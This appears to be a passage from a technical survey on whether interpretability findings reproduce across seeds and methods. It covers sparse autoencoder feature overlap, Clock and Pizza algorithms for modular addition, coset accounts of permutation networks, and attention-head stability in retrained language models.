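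On three language tasks, certified circuits matched the 100% accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits with 38–75% fewer edges. For image classifiers, the researchers searched for each circuit again using unusual images of the same objects. The certified circuits from this second search generally overlapped more with their originals than the ordinary ones did. The largest gains in overlap were 100% and 85%, on two sets of difficult photographs. On a set of images from unfamiliar categories, the overlap varied widely for both kinds of circuit.

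The guarantee covers only changes to the examples, for edges with a clear vote, in one model and with one discovery method at fixed settings. It ensures only a majority after those changes, so an edge could still fall below τ and drop out of a new certified circuit. If the discovery method makes the same mistake on every subsample, the certified circuit will contain that mistake. The theorem doesn't apply to a second training run, because retraining changes the model itself.

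### Retraining a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders add another source of randomness because their training starts from random weights. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations can therefore learn different features.

Comparing two sparse autoencoders requires deciding which of their features correspond. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines the activations that turn it on, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They paired the features once by encoder and once by decoder, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both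 pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The vectors can be compared directly because both autoencoders read the same activations. The activations of two different models could differ by an arbitrary rotation, which would make a direct comparison unreliable.

Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each on one MLP of Pythia-160m, using the same data in the same order. The two shared only 42% of their features. Autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia activations, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the others.

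Some of these unmatched features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation predicted its activity well. Yet the most similar feature in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10. A single autoencoder can therefore miss features that a researcher would want to know about, so failing to find a feature in a second model is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

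Overlap was higher with smaller dictionaries, fewer features active at a time, and longer training. It was also higher for ReLU autoencoders, which penalise the total amount of activity, than for TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k largest activations. Earlier researchers had found that more than 90% of features were shared in GPT-2, but they used smaller ReLU autoencoders.

### How the threshold changes the answer

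Two vectors can be about 45 degrees apart and still meet a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7. Suppose two autoencoders each describe the same plane with two directions at right angles, and the second pair is rotated by 40 degrees from the first. Each direction then has a similarity of 0.77 with its partner, so the autoencoders share all their features at a threshold of 0.7 and none at 0.8, even though they describe the same plane.

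The choice of vectors matters as much. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on images of handwritten digits. With one common set-up, 48% of features had a decoder match above 0.7, but only 1.7% were shared under Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule. Requiring one-to-one pairing makes little difference, since Paulo and Belrose got nearly the same percentage when they let several features share a partner.

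Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, replaced the single percentage with a score for each feature. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the initial weights. For each feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder vector with a similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of them, much higher than the 42% for Pythia-160m. However, this rule ignores the encoder, and the two studies used different models and dictionary sizes.

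About 52% of the features were "stable", meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% were "unstable", reappearing in at most 5%. Raising the threshold lowered the stable share and raised the unstable share for every type of autoencoder, but kept the types in the same order. At similar levels of sparsity, they compared as follows:

| Type | Features active at once | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
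|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with activity penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned cutoff per feature) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

The most stable autoencoder here also reconstructs the activations least well, so a high overlap isn't enough to recommend a method.

### What the unstable features contain

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much stable and unstable features matter by removing them from the reconstruction. They removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features still did far more harm, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions when they fed the reconstruction back into the model. Unstable features more often responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, while stable ones more often tracked phrases and broader meanings.

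Although the individual unstable directions rarely reappeared, those from one autoencoder spanned roughly the same subspace as those from another, as in the example of the rotated plane, so they are not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data built from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features, but not that it produces all of them. In GPT-2 the shared subspace is much larger, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, so knowing it narrows down the features only modestly.

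They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Very few features were stable, but automatically written explanations could still score well. A convincing description of a feature therefore doesn't show that the feature will reappear when the analysis is repeated.

Longer training lowers the unstable share, but in the main set-up the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues had more success when they pooled features from several autoencoders, built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often and trained it briefly. This dictionary was more stable and reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder.

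Jedryszek and Crook tried a simpler change, adding a penalty on large weights during training. On Pythia-70m, this raised the fraction of live features that were strictly shared from under 2% to about 35%. A feature is live if its encoder and decoder vectors still point in roughly similar directions. Most of the gain comes from having fewer live features. In the setting where they report the counts, the penalty cut live features from 16,384 to 1,699, while the number shared rose from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a better dictionary size, but they did not train an ordinary autoencoder of the smaller size to check.

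## Small networks that learn arithmetic

An analysis can give the same explanation every time it is repeated on one model and still be wrong. Small networks trained on arithmetic allow a stricter check than repetition, because researchers can write down algorithms that would solve the task, test the network on every possible input, and train hundreds of copies with different seeds.

The usual task is modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number p. Hours on a clock work this way with p = 12, so six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock.

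### The Clock algorithm

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer solved this task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues called the method the Clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). It uses the angle w = 2πk/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency. For p = 12 and k = 1, w is 30°, the angle between neighbouring hours on a clock face.

1. Place a and b on a circle, at (cos wa, sin wa) and (cos wb, sin wb).
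2. Add the two angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

3. Score each possible answer c by the dot product of this new point with (cos wc, sin wc):

logit(c) = cos(w(a + b)) · cos wc + sin(w(a + b)) · sin wc = cos(w(a + b − c))

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. For 8 + 6, the angles 240° and 180° add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2. So 2 gets a logit of 1, while its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0.87.

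Networks widen this narrow gap by adding the logits from several frequencies. At k = 5, for example, the answer 2 again gets a logit of 1, but its neighbours get −0.87. Adding the logits from both frequencies gives 2 a total of 2 and its neighbours a total of 0.

### The Pizza algorithm

Step 2 of the Clock multiplies coordinates of a by coordinates of b. Attention can do this, because it multiplies the vectors it moves by weights that themselves depend on the input. Zhong and colleagues also trained a transformer with constant attention, which can only average the two vectors. It solved the task anyway, by working with the midpoint of the two points:

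midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

For 8 + 6 at k = 1, the midpoint lies in the direction 210°, halfway between 180° and 240°, at a distance of cos 30° = 0.87 from the centre. The sum 1 + 1 has the same answer, but its midpoint is in the opposite direction, at 30°. All pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints on this line through the centre. Doubling the angle gives both ends of the line the same direction, since 2 × 210° and 2 × 30° are both equivalent to 60°.

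A network can double an angle t approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and ReLU neurons can compute absolute values as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The logits are then

logit(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the Clock formula with an extra factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are. For 8 + 6 the factor is 0.87. For 8 + 2 it is cos 90° = 0, because 8 and 2 are opposite each other on the clock face and their midpoint is the centre. The centre is also the midpoint for 9 + 3 and 7 + 1, which have different answers, so every candidate answer gets a logit of 0.

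A Pizza network therefore needs another frequency. At k = 2, the numbers 8 and 2 land on the same point and the factor is 1. But this frequency repeats every six hours, so the answers 10 and 4 tie. In fact every odd frequency gives 0 for this pair and every even one leaves the tie. Zhong and colleagues found a trick in their network that would break it, which they called an "accompanying pizza". The network reads the midpoint at the doubled frequency directly, without doubling its angle again, and reverses the sign:

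extra logit(c) = −cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

With w = 30°, this gives 10 a logit of 1 and 4 a logit of −1. Zhong and colleagues trained their networks modulo 59, where no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still have a factor close to 0.

### How Zhong and colleagues told them apart

In the Pizza algorithm, only the sum of the two input vectors matters, so a small change to a's vector has the same effect as the same change to b's. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of changing one vector depends on the other. "Gradient symmetricity" measures how similar the effects of changing a's and b's vectors are in a trained network. It was 99.4% in the network with constant attention and 33.4% in the one with ordinary attention.

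A second measure, "distance irrelevance", is the variation in the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same a − b, divided by the variation among all pairs. It should be low for a Pizza network, whose logits depend on a − b. The two networks scored 0.17 and 0.85.

Zhong and colleagues then kept only one circle of the constant-attention network's input vectors. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the resulting logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

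To find out what moves a network from one algorithm to the other, they blended learned and constant attention:

attention used = α × learned attention + (1 − α) × constant attention

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer networks with values of α between 0 and 1 and widths from 32 to 512. As α rose, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher α. They suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, because each attention weight is still a single number. So networks trained on the same task to the same perfect accuracy could differ internally because of one architectural setting.

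This description fits only a minority of the networks, however. Input vectors formed circles in 34% of the one-layer networks with perfect validation accuracy, and in 6–12% of networks with two to four layers. The criterion was strict, so some of the excluded networks may have had vectors that were nearly circular. In others the vectors lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms those networks use for later work.

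### One algorithm or two?

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, trained networks with constant attention, which should use the Pizza algorithm. But the Clock formula fitted the full logits of their main network better than the Pizza formula did, with an R² of 0.98 compared with 0.86, because most neurons also responded weakly to twice their main frequency. This response adds a term of the same form as the accompanying pizza. The term is largest where the Pizza factor is near 0, so the total depends much less on a − b. Zhong and colleagues had isolated single circles, which removes this term, so both results can be right.

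Yip and colleagues also gave a more exact account of how the neurons double the angle. Each neuron has its own phase φ, and together they approximate an integral over φ from −π to π:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. In the main network the error of this approximation was only 3–5%.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are both cases of one algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem splits a problem modulo 12 into separate problems modulo 3 and modulo 4. For 8 + 6, the remainder is 2 in both. The numbers below 12 with that remainder are {2, 5, 8, 11} modulo 3 and {2, 6, 10} modulo 4. Each of these sets of numbers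 with the same remainder is called a coset. Only 2 is in both, so 2 is the answer modulo 12.

A prime such as 59 can't be split this way, so McCracken and colleagues define approximate cosets, on which a wave has similar rather than equal values. A wave of frequency 5 modulo 59 has nearly the same value at 0, 12 and 24, because 5 × 12 = 60, just one more than 59. Each neuron responds when the answer lies in one approximate coset. When the network uses several frequencies, only the correct answer lies in a matching approximate coset for every frequency.

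The account assumes that the input to each first-layer neuron, before the ReLU, is a sum of two simple waves:

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

McCracken and colleagues fitted such waves to MLPs and to Clock and Pizza transformers with one to four layers. Replacing the neurons with the fitted waves preserved perfect accuracy across a wide range of training settings, although later transformer layers also needed waves in a + b. They proved that a number of frequencies proportional to log p is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the rest, and found that the number in trained networks also grew logarithmically. Modulo 66, which is not prime, networks tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets. This result is especially good evidence because the Clock and Pizza formulas alone do not predict it.

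Clock and Pizza may still differ in their details. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their data differently.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that trained networks don't learn the Clock at all. They took two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released and examined all the first-layer neurons with a given frequency as a group. If attention had already added the angles, the inputs to these neurons would trace a circle. In both networks the inputs instead filled a disc, as midpoints do, and two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance.

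This is strong evidence against the original description of the Clock network, but the two kinds of network still differ. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied Zhong's two measures to many more networks, the results for constant and ordinary attention overlapped but differed on average, especially for gradient symmetricity. Some neurons in the ordinary-attention networks also responded to a wave in a + b, so attention seems to do a little of the multiplication.

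MLPs that received the two vectors side by side, instead of their sum, learned a different shape. Their neurons keep both angles, which takes four dimensions and forms a torus, like the surface of a ring doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that the disc is a flattened torus and count both as one family. However, flattening loses information because it merges points that are separate on the torus, such as those for 8 + 2 and 9 + 3 at k = 1.

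### Combining permutations

Modular addition is one example of combining the elements of a group. A harder example is combining two shuffles of five cards into a single shuffle. The 120 possible shuffles form the group S₅, and the result can depend on which shuffle comes first.

Chughtai and colleagues, whose networks supported weak but not strong universality, explained them with representations. A representation ρ assigns each shuffle a matrix so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), where ab is the combined shuffle. It is irreducible if it can't be broken down into smaller representations. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

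1. Look up ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Give each answer c the logit tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)), where c⁻¹ undoes c and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The trace is largest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix. For modular addition, the matrices are 2 × 2 rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock is a special case. In the S₅ network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, two irreducible representations explained 85% of the variance in the logits. Removing the ρ(ab) part of the neurons' activity for the larger representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

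Stander, Yu and colleagues (*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, 2023) recreated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. Suppose the network must decide whether the combined shuffle moves the card in place 1 to place 5. The first shuffle moves that card to some place m, and the second moves the card in some place n to place 5. The combined shuffle moves the card from place 1 to place 5 exactly when m = n.

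A neuron can test whether m = n by assigning the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five possibilities for m, and the opposite values to those for n, so that the two values cancel only if m = n. ReLU outputs zero for negative totals, so a second neuron with all signs reversed detects those. Both neurons output zero when the card goes from 1 to 5, and one of them is active otherwise. Repeating this for all 25 combinations of starting and finishing place identifies the shuffle. The shuffles that move a given card to a given place form a coset, and the networks also used other kinds of coset.

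Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and tested the coset account by intervening on them. Reversing the sign of the values for one of the two shuffles reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which removes the need for paired neurons, greatly reduced the loss. The coset account predicts this improvement, which the matrix account does not explain. They also found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the one-dimensional "sign" representation, whose matrices are just 1 and −1. They proved that counting the cosets shared by ab and c gives logits that correlate with the trace, so the logits that Chughtai and colleagues had cited fit both accounts.

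Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that connects the two. For the larger representation in the S₅ example, which is four-dimensional, the weights contain five evenly spaced vectors, one for each card, and shuffling the cards simply rearranges these vectors. One part of a neuron's input has the form

bᵀρ(x)a

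where x is a shuffle, b is one of the five vectors and a is a fixed vector. A shuffle can only turn b into one of the five vectors, so this expression has at most five values, and the shuffles that send b to the same vector form a coset. The representation is in the weights, as Chughtai and colleagues said, and the neurons respond to cosets, as Stander and colleagues said.

Wu and colleagues tested this explanation with a program that uses it, together with a network's weights, to prove a minimum accuracy for the network without trying every input. The program ran three times as fast as trying them all and proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the S₅ networks. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. The bound was weaker for the other 55% of networks, possibly because the explanation was incomplete or because the proof method was too crude.

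### What changed with the seed

Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks with different initial weights and different training sums. Most used three to five main frequencies, spread roughly evenly over all the possible values. Chughtai and colleagues found that 50 S₅ networks varied in how many representations they learned, which ones, and in what order. The choice of representations was far from even. The sign representation and one of the four-dimensional ones were the most common, and no network learned the six-dimensional one.

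The symmetry of the tasks probably explains much of this contrast. When p is prime, multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant turns one frequency into another and leaves the addition table intact, so the task does not favour any frequency. Relabelling the shuffles cannot turn the sign representation into a four-dimensional one. The frequencies are also not all interchangeable modulo 66, where McCracken and colleagues found clear preferences.

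The kinds of parts varied much less. Over 99% of the neurons in the permutation networks that Stander and colleagues trained showed some concentration on cosets, and every network had at least two neurons for the sign. A researcher who had studied one S₅ network could therefore predict that the next would use cosets and estimate the odds of each representation appearing, but could not predict which representations it would contain.

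### Disputes about networks and disputes about descriptions

Two accounts of a network disagree if they predict different results for an experiment on the same weights. Accounts disagree in this sense about whether attention adds the angles before they reach the MLP, and about whether the S₅ networks multiply matrices. The evidence now favours the view that attention mostly does not add the angles, and that the S₅ networks use cosets rather than general matrix multiplication.

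Whether Clock and Pizza are "the same algorithm" depends on how they are described. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* treats two models as sharing an interpretation if the steps of one program match parts of both models under intervention. The program "find the angle of a + b at several frequencies, then choose the best-fitting answer" could describe both Clock and Pizza, but a program with the step "take the midpoint" describes only Pizza.

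Numerical measures of a network can also depend on how the network is described. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) measured the rank of a network that adds modulo 7. Rank is roughly the number of independent ways small changes to the weights can alter the outputs. It was 294 in an unrestricted description and 6 in a more restricted one. Untrained networks had the same two ranks, so the difference came from the descriptions rather than from anything the network had learned.

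How detailed an explanation needs to be depends on its purpose. The approximate Chinese remainder account is enough to predict roughly how many frequencies a new network will use, but not what happened when Zhong and colleagues reduced their networks to one circle. The constant-attention network failed completely at particular values of a − b, while the ordinary-attention network's accuracy did not depend on a − b.

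### From arithmetic to language models

Answering "What month is six months after August?" requires addition modulo 12. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes an experiment by Feucht and colleagues in which Llama-3.1-8B reused one base-10 addition mechanism for months, weekdays and hours. It did so even though language models represent the months in a loop, as Karkada and colleagues found, which might suggest something like a Clock or a Pizza. A network trained only on sums modulo 12 has no ordinary addition to reuse. The small networks were thus a poor guide to the mechanism here, despite sharing the task and the circular feature with the language model.

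*Assign and Add* (2026) took a step towards realistic conditions by training a two-layer transformer on modular sums in which variables could stand for the numbers. The second-layer MLP did the addition whether or not the sums contained variables, which suggests that a compact arithmetic circuit can persist when the task is somewhat larger.

The experimental methods carry over to language models better than the circuits do. Researchers can look for an intervention for which rival explanations predict different results, as Stander and colleagues did when they replaced ReLU. But they can't try every input to a language model, and for most of what it does, nobody can list the possible algorithms in advance. For the arithmetic networks, group theory lists the frequencies and representations that a network trained from a new seed might use. Without such a list, the only way to learn what a new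 seed changes in a language model is to train the model again and compare.

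## Language models retrained with new random seeds

The original Pythia language models had one training run per size. To find out how much of a model depends on chance, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained nine more at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for 50 runs in all. Each run has 154 public checkpoints and lasts 143,000 steps of about two million tokens each.

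Each new seed changes both the initial weights and the data order, so separating their effects would require runs that vary only the data order. The training code shuffles the documents and then joins them into fixed-length passages, so runs with different seeds train on the same documents cut into different passages.

### What the fifty runs share

Accuracy on multiple-choice tests rose above chance at around step 1,000, or two billion tokens, in nearly all the runs. Van der Wal and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read information such as parts of speech from a model's activations. The probes improved fastest between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and then mostly levelled off. Their accuracy followed almost the same curve in models of different sizes, with an average correlation of 0.99.

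The weights also go through common phases. Van der Wal and colleagues computed statistics of each checkpoint's weights, such as their overall size, and fitted a model that uses these statistics to assign each checkpoint to one of five states. In 48 of the 50 runs, the weights never returned to an earlier state. The timing of transitions was similar across seeds at the four smaller model sizes but varied much more at 410 million parameters, where the first transition came at step 18,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 23,000 steps.

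Individual answers vary more than these averages suggest. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers of different runs using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was about 0.5 at the end of training. If two models choose equally often among four options, they agree by chance on 25% of questions, and a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5%. So two runs with nearly the same accuracy can give different answers to more than a third of the questions. They could still have the same circuits, because a small model often gives several options similar probabilities, and a slight change in those probabilities can change its answer. Kappa was higher at step 1,000, about 0.7, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models were all still giving the same wrong default answers.

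### Runs that go wrong

The two exceptional runs both trained models with 410 million parameters. Their loss spiked during training, their weights went back to earlier states, and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations below the average for that size. Their weights began to diverge from the other runs' well before accuracy fell. But van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final accuracy reliably, so the method gives little useful warning. On these figures, someone who trained a single model of this size would have had a one in five chance of studying an abnormal one.

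Failed training runs can mislead interpretability researchers because they can look easier to explain. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained eight models with the GPT-2 Small architecture that differed only in initial weights and data order. Five converged, with perplexities between 19.0 and 19.7 (lower perplexity means the model predicts text better). The other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5.

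Oskin scored how well the weights of each model's neurons identify the tokens that activate them. The failed models scored higher (41 to 49) than the good ones (34 to 38). The failed models had also lost much of their internal variety. By one measure, the activations in their early layers used 30 to 46 directions, compared with 98 to 107 in the good models. If most neurons respond to the same few things, each one is easy to name, but the names are nearly all the same. In one collapsed model, the neurons looked exceptionally easy to name, yet 1,536 of them received only nine different names.

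Oskin excluded the three failed runs because of their perplexity before calculating any legibility scores. That order seems right, since it prevents a researcher from choosing the runs that give the neatest explanations.

### Matching heads between runs

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared individual attention heads in a much larger set of runs. Their small transformers had 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLPs. They trained each design with Adam and with AdamW, which adds weight decay (shrinking the weights slightly at every step). They trained each of the 24 resulting configurations 50 times on two billion tokens. They also trained GPT-2 Small on nine billion tokens, five times with each optimiser, for a total of 26 configurations and 1,210 models.

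They compared heads by their attention patterns. A pattern is a table A in which each row shows how one position in the text divides its attention among itself and the earlier positions. If two models read the same prompt, their tables have the same rows and columns, so rotating one model's residual stream doesn't affect the comparison. The score for head i in one model comes from four steps:

1. Take a head j in the same layer of another run and calculate the cosine similarity between the two heads' patterns on one prompt.
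2. Average this over a set of 100 prompts.
3. Repeat for every head j in that layer and keep the highest average.
4. Average the result over all the other runs.

In symbols, with N runs and a set of prompts P,

Sᵢ = 1/(N − 1) · Σₙ maxⱼ [ 1/|P| · Σₚ cos(Aᵢ(p), Aⱼⁿ(p)) ]

where Aⱼⁿ(p) is the pattern of head j in run n on prompt p. Keeping the best match makes the numbering of the heads irrelevant. However, it allows several heads in one model to match the same head in another.

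In the 8-layer models with 8 heads per layer, the average score was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. Across the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was roughly 40% to 80% of the way through, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. When Bali and colleagues let each head match a head in any layer, the scores rose only slightly. A head's best match was still usually in the same layer, although many heads in the middle of the network matched best with one in a neighbouring layer. Heads with similar attention patterns therefore tend to be at similar depths in different runs.

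### What the matching score measures

An attention pattern shows where a head reads from, but not what information it copies or how later layers use it, so two heads with identical patterns could write different things to the residual stream. Some heads put nearly all their attention on the first token and often do very little, yet any two of them would get a perfect score. The measure can also miss a shared function when one model splits a job between two heads, because both may have different patterns from the single head that does the job in another model.

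Bali and colleagues don't report what score unrelated heads would get, and it would not be zero. Attention weights are never negative, and the first position can attend only to itself, so all patterns overlap to some extent. Consider a head that spreads its attention evenly over all the available positions and another that always attends to the previous token. On a prompt of n tokens, their cosine similarity is

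√[(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / n]

The score for this pair is 0.68 for 5 tokens, 0.42 for 20 and 0.30 for 50. The main prompts were meant to be 15 to 80 tokens long, so 0.70 is well above the pair's score at those lengths. But the best of 8 or 16 candidates will score higher than a typical one, and we would need to measure a baseline to know by how much.

Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens, and attributed this to more varied interactions between tokens. By the same calculation, some of the fall would occur anyway, because the overlap between unrelated patterns shrinks as prompts get longer.

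Matching may also cause part of the dip in the middle layers. Heads in the early and late layers resembled the other heads in their own layer, while heads in the middle layers were more distinctive. If all the heads in a layer look alike, any of them is a good match for any head in the same layer of another model. A useful baseline would be each head's best match among the other heads in its own layer. If its best match in another run is no better than that, the individual head has not really recurred.

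Bali and colleagues also ablated heads one at a time and report that unstable heads matter more in later layers. If so, the heads that matter most in those layers would be the hardest to find again in another run. But they describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy, so the result needs confirmation.

### The optimiser and the residual stream

Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation was negative in all 18 configurations with more than two layers, but it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. Because weight decay limits weight growth, Bali and colleagues then tried AdamW. It made heads clearly more stable in all the models without MLPs and in the 8- and 12-layer models with them, but made little difference in the shallower models with MLPs. Perplexity barely changed, so two training recipes that seem equally good can differ in how reproducible their heads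 are.

The GPT-2 Small comparison is weaker evidence for the effect of weight decay than the comparisons in smaller models, because its AdamW runs also used twice the learning rate of its Adam runs. In the smaller models, the learning rates were the same.

Developers usually train large language models with weight decay, so the plain Adam figures, probably including the 0.70, are likely to overstate the instability of current models with similar designs. The location of the dip may generalise better, because AdamW did not move it significantly. Training also used unusually small batches of five passages, or about 5,000 tokens, compared with two million tokens in Pythia. Bali and colleagues did not test newer optimisers such as Muon.

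Bali and colleagues reported that the residual stream is more stable across seeds than the attention heads that write to it. They compared streams using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which computes how similar a model's activations are for each pair of prompts and then compares these similarities between models. CKA is a reasonable choice because it ignores rotations. But they compared heads using the cosine similarity between attention patterns, which is on a different scale, so a higher CKA score does not establish that the stream is more stable. The result is still plausible, because the outputs of different sets of heads can add up to a similar stream.

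### When simple heads form

Trott used the Pythia seeds to follow one simple kind of head through training. For each head h, he measured the average attention from each token to the one before it:

Rₕ = 1/(n − 1) · Σᵢ Aₕ(i, i − 1)

where i runs from 2 to n, the number of tokens in the sentence. A score of 1 means that the head attends only to the previous token. Trott calculated this on ten English stories for nine seeds at each of four sizes, and recorded the highest score in each model at 16 checkpoints.

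Previous-token attention began to rise between steps 512 and 2,000 in models of every size. The curves for different seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, and those for different sizes 0.95. The shared starting point is better evidence of similar development than these correlations, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will be highly correlated. The curves for larger models began to rise slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached higher scores.

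The location of the strongest previous-token head was less regular. In the 14-million-parameter models, it was usually in layer 3 or 4 of six, depending on the seed. Trott notes that he measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, did run such tests, for heads that help a model distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" (food) and "friendly lamb" (an animal). They measured the distance between the model's internal vectors for the word in pairs of sentences and checked how well it predicted human judgements of how related the two meanings were. The distances explained 15% of the variation in the judgements for the 14-million-parameter model and 52% for the 410-million-parameter one.

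In the smaller model, two heads in layer 3 learned to attend from "lamb" to the word before it at about the time performance improved. Ablating them reduced performance by about 21 percentage points more than ablating other heads in the same layer, measured as a share of the intact model's score. But neither was a general disambiguation head. When Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to something like "friendly sort of lamb", one of the heads attended to "of" instead, as a previous-token head would. The other still attended to "friendly", but did not reliably attend to the informative word when it was a verb or another noun.

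Several heads in the larger model kept working under all these changes. Ablating them had a far smaller effect, which disappeared in the final layers, perhaps because other heads perform the same function. A head that passes more tests of what it attends to can therefore be less necessary to the model.

Rivière and Trott repeated the attention measurements on nine seeds of the smaller model. In every seed, the largest change came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most to the informative word was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the others. This closely resembles Trott's result for previous-token heads, but the two results may not be independent. In the original sentences the informative word always comes just before the noun, so an ordinary previous-token head would score highly on both measures. The altered phrases and the ablations would help to tell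 the two kinds of head apart, but Rivière and Trott did not repeat them on the other seeds.

### Skills that some runs never learn

Some abilities vary much more between runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) replaced the last attention layer and the output matrix of models from Qwen2.5, a public language model family, with new random weights. They then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and repeated this 80 times for each mixture.

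With 10% MMLU questions in the mixture, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model fell into two groups. One group scored close to 0% because it did not give valid answers, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The groups therefore differed mainly in whether they had learned the test format. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored close to 0%, and with more than 20%, all scored around 25% or higher. Every run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model also scored around 25% or higher with the 10% mixture.

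The runs still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues used the loss on the test questions, which varies continuously, so the split does not depend on scoring answers as right or wrong. The distribution of training loss across runs had a single peak and would not have revealed the split. The 80 runs are not complete retrainings, since they share all their other pretrained layers, but they show that new weights in a small part of a model can be enough to produce different outcomes.

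Zhao and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" A model could learn to move the main auxiliary verb, which is the English rule, or the first auxiliary verb. The rules give different results for a sentence like "The dog that can bark will sleep", where only the English rule gives "Will the dog that can bark sleep?" The question examples in training fitted both rules, while other sentences in the data favoured one or the other. When 90% of those other sentences favoured the English rule, most of the 80 six-layer models scored 100% on sentences where the rules differ, but some scored 0%. A score of 0% suggests that a model consistently follows the other rule, so it is stronger evidence of an internal difference than a moderate kappa.

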